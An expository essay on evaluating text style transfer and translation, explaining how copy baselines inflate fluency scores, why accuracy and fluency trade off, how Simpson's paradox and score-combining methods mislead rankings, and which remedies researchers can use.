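People usually wrote the source sentences, so they tend to be fluent. If raters give those sentences an average fluency of 4.7, a system that returns them all unchanged will also get about 4.7. A system that rewrites them can introduce an error with each change. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Text Style Transfer*, point out that changing one pixel hardly affects how a picture looks, while changing a word at random will probably alter a sentence's meaning. Changing a word can also make the sentence ungrammatical. For example, replacing "advice" with "suggestions" in "She gave him a piece of advice" also requires removing "a piece of".

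Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of leaving a visible flaw, and raters give a clean sentence a score of 5 and a flawed one 3.

| Edits in the sentence | Chance that it is still clean | Average fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 77% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 4.2 |

If a system is equally likely to introduce an error with each edit, its fluency score falls as it makes more edits, so the score partly measures how little the system changed.

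Real systems show the same advantage. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) tested a copy baseline, which returns the source sentence unchanged. They used two datasets, one pairing formal with informal English and the other pairing Shakespeare's plays with modern versions. They used one automatic classifier to check whether each output was grammatically acceptable and another to check whether it was in the requested style.

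| Output | Fluent, formality | Requested style, formality | Fluent, Shakespeare | Requested style, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy baseline | 88.4% | 5.2% | 79.1% | 9.6% |
| UNMT (2019) | 52.5% | 78.5% | 49.6% | 70.5% |
| DLSM (2020) | 53.7% | 78.0% | 49.4% | 71.1% |
| STRAP, the team's own system | 90.4% | 67.7% | 85.2% | 71.7% |
| Human-written versions | 89.7% | 93.3% | 79.1% | 90.4% |

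The copy baseline was about as fluent as the human versions and about 30 points ahead of UNMT and DLSM, two leading systems of the time. STRAP is also fluent, even though it rewrites a lot. It uses GPT-2 to paraphrase the source into plainer wording, and a second model then rewrites the paraphrase in the requested style.

Krishna and colleagues also ran STRAP on the formality sentences without the paraphrasing step. Its success at reaching the requested style fell from 67.7% to 27.5%, but its fluency fell only from 90.4% to 88.2%, and its score for meaning rose. On fluency and meaning alone, the two versions look about equally good. When the team instead let STRAP choose less predictable words, style success rose to 76.8% and fluency fell to 77.4%.

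Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, found a similar pattern in three systems that turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. They ran each system at several settings, and the more a setting changed the style, the less natural the outputs were and the less content they kept. The naturalness figures show little more than a trend, because they came from a classifier that agreed with human raters on only about two-thirds of pairs, where guessing would give half.

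A copy also inherits the source's faults, so copying is a good strategy only when the sources read well. When Krishna and colleagues converted between Shakespeare and tweets, the classifier accepted 69.2% of the copies but 81.1% of STRAP's outputs.

### Why translation is different

A translator can't return the source unchanged but can follow its wording closely, which often makes the translation stiff. For example, a German who understands nothing of a conversation may say "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof". The word-for-word translation, "I understand only train station", sounds like a mistake in English. "It's all Greek to me" sounds natural but doesn't mention a train station.

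Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, explain this tension with probabilities. Let x be the source and y a translation. The probability of y as a sentence of the target language, p(y), stands for fluency. The probability of getting back to x from y, written p(x|y), stands for accuracy, because a translation that drops a detail makes the source harder to recover. Bayes' rule connects them:

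p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) ÷ p(x)

The probability of the translation given the source, p(y|x), is a rough measure of how good the translation is overall. Since p(x) is the same for every translation of one sentence, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)p(y). If two translations are equally good overall and one is twice as probable as a piece of German, the source must be half as probable given that one. So among equally good translations, the more fluent ones must be less accurate. The argument doesn't cover bad translations, which can be both less fluent and less accurate.

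Lim and colleagues illustrate this with German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book." The three below all contain "Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches" ("you a refund of the book") and differ only in the verb. Annotators marked the errors in each translation. Accuracy and fluency scores each start at 25 and lose 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. The last two columns show log probabilities from a translation model, where a number closer to zero means more probable.

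| Verb in the translation | Accuracy, human | Fluency, human | Accuracy, model | Fluency, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gab | 23.0 | 25.0 | −10.81 | −56.0 |
| habe … ausgestellt | 24.3 | 24.7 | −6.13 | −64.0 |
| stellte … aus | 25.0 | 23.0 | −6.44 | −70.0 |

The first translation uses "gab" ("gave"), which is natural but less exact than "issued". The second uses the exact verb, "ausstellen", in the tense people use in conversation. The third uses the same verb in the simple past, like the English. Germans normally use that form of the verb only in formal writing, so the translation closest to the source's wording is the least fluent.

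The human scores for the three translations add up to 48, 49 and 48, so accuracy and fluency nearly balance. The three are not equally good by the model's measure. Its accuracy figure is slightly higher for the second than for the third, and its overall probability for the first is about 85 times that for the third.

Lim and colleagues list eight translations of this sentence. Five have full marks for fluency and two have full marks for accuracy, but none has both. The correlation between the two scores across the eight translations is about −0.76.

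### Simpson's paradox

Lim and colleagues then checked whether human ratings show the same trade-off in two large collections of translations. One has 11,219 source passages from news and TED talks, each with about ten machine translations. The other has 1,079 passages, each with about ten translations by learners. For each passage, they calculated the correlation between accuracy and fluency across its translations.

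In both collections, most of these correlations were negative. They were also significantly lower than those the team got by randomly re-pairing the accuracy and fluency scores within each passage. But when the team pooled all the translations in each collection, the correlation was +0.392 for the machine translations and −0.085 for the learners' translations.

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship found within several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Here is a made-up example with three translations of an easy sentence and three of a hard one.

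| Sentence | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 23 | 25 |
| Easy | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| Easy | 3 | 25 | 23 |
| Hard | 1 | 15 | 17 |
| Hard | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Hard | 3 | 17 | 15 |

Within each sentence, a translation that scores one point higher on accuracy scores one point lower on fluency, so the correlation is −1. Across all six translations it is +0.92, because the hard sentence lowers both scores for all its translations. The pooled correlation mostly reflects differences in difficulty between sentences. This may be why many translation researchers concluded that raters can't tell accuracy from fluency, and why the field's annual evaluation merged the two into one score. The within-sentence correlation is the relevant one for choosing between translations of the same sentence.

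The learners' translations show no positive correlation even when pooled. Lim and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since 63.5% of these translations received full marks for fluency and 70.6% for accuracy. They also warn that scores built from error counts fall in a narrow range, which makes translations of the same passage hard to compare.

Error counts can also make a trade-off appear where there is none, because an annotator who finds a clumsy phrase usually has to record it under one category. If every translation of a passage had exactly one minor error, and annotators recorded some as accuracy errors and others as fluency errors, the correlation between accuracy and fluency scores would be −1 even if no translator had traded one quality for the other. The link between the ratings and the probability argument is also weak, since passages with a strong trade-off in the model's probabilities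 were no more likely than others to have one in the human scores. The trade-off within sentences is probably real, but its size in these data is uncertain.

The same formula shows why copying scores so well within one language. If the output is the source, recovering the source is trivial, so accuracy is as high as it can be. Fluency is high too if the source reads well. A copy therefore doesn't trade accuracy for fluency, and it falls short only on style, which the formula leaves out.

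### Literary translation on a large scale

Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, looked for a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The translations came from people, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a recent translation model from Google.

Griebel and Underwood measured the fluency of these paragraphs without human raters. They replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a classifier to tell translated paragraphs from paragraphs of novels first written in English. The classifier was right 76% of the time. A paragraph counted as fluent if its grammar looked like that of an English original. They measured faithfulness to the source with COMET-KIWI, an automatic quality score.

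Long paragraphs tended to score lower on both fluency and faithfulness, which masked part of any trade-off between them. After adjusting for length, the correlation between the two scores was −0.08 for human translations, −0.05 for Google Translate and +0.01 for TranslateGemma. At a correlation of −0.08, one score explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. However, this correlation was calculated across different paragraphs, so there could be a stronger trade-off among translations of the same paragraph (Simpson's paradox).

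The measures may also create some of the pattern. Griebel and Underwood suggest that COMET-KIWI may favour translations that keep the source's structure. The English novels date from 1800 to 1930, so the classifier may rate ordinary modern English as less "original". That could help explain why only 15% of TranslateGemma's paragraphs passed the halfway mark for fluency, compared with 28% of the human ones. The result is consistent with translations being slightly less fluent when they stay close to the source, but it is little evidence of what readers would notice.

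### Adding scores and multiplying them

Style transfer studies usually give each system three scores, and researchers often want a single ranking. How they combine the scores determines whether a system can rank well by copying the source.

| Output | Fluency | Meaning | Style | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Real rewrite | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

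Averaging the three scores lets the copy's two perfect scores offset its complete failure on style, whereas multiplying them gives zero. In Krishna and colleagues' formality results, the copy baseline has a plain average of 57.9, close to the 60.0 for UNMT and 59.8 for DLSM.

Multiplying scores works only if the worst possible score is zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, a copy that gets 5, 5 and 1 has a product of 25, while a modest rewrite that gets 3, 3 and 2.5 has a product of 22.5. Researchers can fix this by first subtracting 1 from every score, which gives the copy a product of 0 and the rewrite a product of 6.

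The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. Krishna and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless system that either copies the source or returns a random human sentence in the requested style. If it does each half the time, its fluency is 1. Its meaning score averages 0.5, because the copies keep all the meaning and the random sentences keep none. Its style score also averages 0.5, because only the random sentences have the requested style. The product of the averages is 0.25, the same as for the real rewrite, although the system never rewrites a sentence.

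Krishna and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the three scores for each sentence and then averaging the products. Fluency and style were each scored 0 or 1, so a sentence that failed either one scored 0 overall. The table compares this joint score with the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three averages. All scores are out of 100 and are for the formality sentences.

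| Output | Geometric mean of averages | Joint score per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy baseline | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human-written versions | 94.2 | 83.8 |

The useless system narrowly beat two of the best systems of its time on the geometric mean, but did much worse than either on the joint score. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 earlier style transfer papers and found that only five combined the scores, and only three combined them sentence by sentence into an absolute score.

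The team also had people judge fluency and meaning, while the classifier still judged style. For each system, three crowd workers labelled each of 150 source-output pairs as "not a paraphrase", "ungrammatical paraphrase" or "grammatical paraphrase". On the formality sentences, 41.3% of STRAP's outputs were grammatical paraphrases in the requested style, against 10.0% of DLSM's and 7.3% of UNMT's. DLSM and UNMT had both reached the requested style more often than STRAP, but fewer than a quarter of their outputs were paraphrases of the source.

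Krishna and colleagues did not show exact copies to the crowd workers. They automatically labelled them "grammatical paraphrase" and relied on the style classifier to reject them. That is a fair way to treat fluency, since a copy of a fluent sentence is also fluent, but it means that only the classifier can penalise copying. In studies of literary style, where even trained readers struggle to recognise the target style, a joint score would be only as reliable as its style judgements.

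Researchers still use combined scores. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, summarise systems with a geometric mean of their style, content and fluency scores. They also found that the usual automatic measure of fluency, how predictable a text is to GPT-2, matched human judgements poorly, and changing the formula for the combined score can't fix that.

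### Fluent output with little variety

A system can safely produce a fluent sentence by copying the source, or by reusing stock phrases or sentences from its training data. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, showed that ratings of single sentences miss this reuse too, since a memorised sentence reads just as well as a new one.

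Hashimoto and colleagues had twenty crowd workers rate how typical each of 100 human sentences and 100 machine sentences was. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the human sentences from the machine ones, using these ratings and the system's own probability for each sentence. The probabilities help because a system that produces a narrow range of sentences gives very low probabilities to many good human sentences. The quality score is twice the classifier's error rate when it has only the human ratings. The diversity score falls when adding the probabilities makes the sentences easier to tell apart. The best value for both scores is 1.

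The table compares two of the temperatures the team tested. At a lower temperature, a system chooses its most probable words more often.

| Task | Temperature | Quality | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Online chat | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Online chat | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

At the lower temperature, the quality of the headlines rose almost to the human level, but their variety fell sharply. One human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which the system had almost no chance of writing because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's management. In the system's own clumsy headline, the Bills sacked someone as "president GM and general manager". The crowd rated both headlines 4.3.

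Variety matters more for style transfer than for translating safety instructions, where one good sentence is enough. A style transfer system limited to the most common wording can't produce most styles. The baseline in the 2019 literary study had this problem.

### Meaning scores that reward similarity

Fluency ratings don't penalise copying, and common automatic measures of meaning reward it. Many of these measures compare the output with the source, so a copy gets the top score and a thorough change of style gets a lower one. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a set of 500 rewrites to expose this. Each source has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that stays close to the source's wording but gets a fact wrong.

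For example, one task was to make the source "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. In one rewrite, the "Great Presidents" of the two countries "strengthen important ties over lunch". In the other, China's president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady. The second shares more words with the source but has the wrong guest.

Three people rated how well each rewrite kept the content. The table shows how closely four automatic measures matched these ratings, and how the measures did on existing collections of real system outputs.

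| Measure of meaning | Correlation with people, real outputs | Correlation with people, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, shared runs of words | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore, similarity of words in context | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT, similarity learned from human ratings | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, told which style to expect | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On the older collections, the similarity measures looked as good as the language model. Pauli and colleagues think this is because the successful outputs there also happened to be close to the source. Their own set deliberately pairs closeness with errors. It shows that the measures can't distinguish a change of style from a change of fact, but because it is an artificial stress test, it doesn't show how often they fail in ordinary use.

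Pauli and colleagues also compared people's scores for fluency and for meaning in four existing collections. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76 in three of them and about zero in the fourth. Copying may explain part of the correlation, since a lightly edited sentence scores well on both. Good systems may also score well on everything, and the correlations can't separate these explanations because they pool many source sentences.

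Pauli and colleagues left fluency measures out of their tests because, in their view, nobody needs the source to judge whether a text is fluent. Mir and colleagues disagree. They asked raters which of two sentences, the source or the output, was more natural, without saying which was which. Raters agreed more than when they scored the output alone, with an average kappa of 0.53 against 0.31 at best. The comparison also sets a useful benchmark, because a copy can only tie with its source, but it doesn't show whether the style changed. Pauli and colleagues are right that fluency can be judged without the source. A copy's high fluency score is therefore correct, but it isn't evidence that the system can rewrite.

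### From copying to a polished default

The copying problem depends on edits being risky, but current language models rarely make grammatical mistakes. If each edit in the first example had a 0.2% chance of introducing a flaw instead of 5%, ten edits would lower the average fluency score by only 0.04. A model could then rewrite every word and still score close to 5, so staying near the source would bring almost no advantage.

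These models have a different safe option, their own habitual style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes 2,700 rewrites of 300 personal narratives by three models. When asked in general terms to improve the text, all three models changed all 13 stylistic features measured, always in the same direction. The rewrites had more varied vocabulary, fewer contractions, fewer first-person words and more elaborate punctuation.

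Human editing doesn't fully undo this. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised a language model's drafts to suit their own style. The revised texts were still closer in style to the model's writing, and to other participants' revised texts, than to what the same people wrote unaided.

The tendency is older than these models. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise eleven styles, including Shakespeare, tweets and song lyrics. It identified the style of 88.9% of the original sentences correctly, but only 42.5% after their GPT-2 paraphraser had rewritten them. The team wanted this effect because their second model then added the new style. A system that stopped after the first step would produce prose in a similar style whatever the source.

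Fluency scores can reward familiar prose more directly than they reward copying. On the Shakespeare sentences, the copy baseline scored 79.1% for fluency and STRAP scored 85.2%. Krishna and colleagues noticed that their fluency classifier often rejected original sentences by James Joyce and the Romantic poets because they were so unlike its training data. Human raters may have a milder version of the same bias. General readers slightly preferred prose from prompted AI models to passages by trained writers, although they were judging overall quality, not just fluency.

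High fluency scores can hide different problems in different systems. Small models and models for languages with little data still make enough mistakes that they can score higher by copying the source. With the strongest models, a high score is more likely to hide a loss of the author's voice. In both cases the sentence reads well, so raters asked only about fluency have no reason to mark it down.

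### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to include a copy baseline by hiding the unchanged sources among the outputs, as is done with human references in translation. With 100 sources and three marks each, this adds 300 marks. If the copies average 4.7 and a system averages 4.6, readers can see that the system's score is not impressive by itself and that they also need to know how much it changed the sources.

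A copy baseline doesn't show which systems copied, and it helps little when every average is close to 5. It also misses drift into a default style, which researchers could detect by adding a second baseline, the same model's rewrite with no particular style requested. If raters can't tell the "gothic" version from this plain rewrite, the model has only polished the sentence.

Another remedy is to report fluency separately for light and heavy edits. In this invented example, system B is more fluent than system A at both levels of change but looks worse overall.

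| System | Light edits | Heavy edits | Overall fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 (80% of outputs) | 4.0 (20%) | 4.64 |
| B | 4.9 (20% of outputs) | 4.2 (80%) | 4.34 |

This is Simpson's paradox again. System A leads only because it makes mostly light edits. Even in the heavy-edit column, though, a system that leaves difficult sentences alone and rewrites only easy ones will have an advantage. Counting changed words is also a crude way to measure editing, since adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning.

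Mir and colleagues recommend going further by running each system at several strengths and plotting naturalness against the amount of style change. Two of their three systems had similar curves, but could have looked very different if each had been run at only one setting. Researchers could ask current models for "a bit more" or "a lot more" of a style, as Pauli and colleagues did when they made their test sentences.

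Joint scores per sentence handle exact copies best, but a system can still score well by making a tiny change that misleads the style measure. Pauli and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few style words to the untouched source gamed an evaluation. Adding "forsooth" to a modern sentence keeps it nearly fluent, preserves its meaning and may lead a classifier to label it Shakespearean. Human judges of style would catch that, at least for styles they know well. A joint score also hides the reason for a failure, so researchers should publish the three separate scores alongside it.

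### When a light edit is the right answer

A good output often stays close to the source. "What a nice café" needs only two small changes to become "What an awful café", and a system that rewrote the rest would do the job badly. Some sources need no change. Krishna and colleagues' classifier classified 5.2% of the unedited formality sources as already being in the requested style.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) argues for restraint in editing. Copyeditors are supposed to make small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice. When language models revised people's essays in response to expert feedback, the results were far from both the original drafts and the revisions people would have made themselves.

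Researchers therefore shouldn't subtract points for similarity to the source. A joint score avoids this penalty because it gives a one-word edit full credit if the edit achieves the requested style and none if it doesn't. Reporting scores by amount of change doesn't penalise light edits either. To test whether a system avoids unnecessary edits, researchers can include some sources that already have the requested style. The system should return these almost unchanged and match the copy baseline's score on them.
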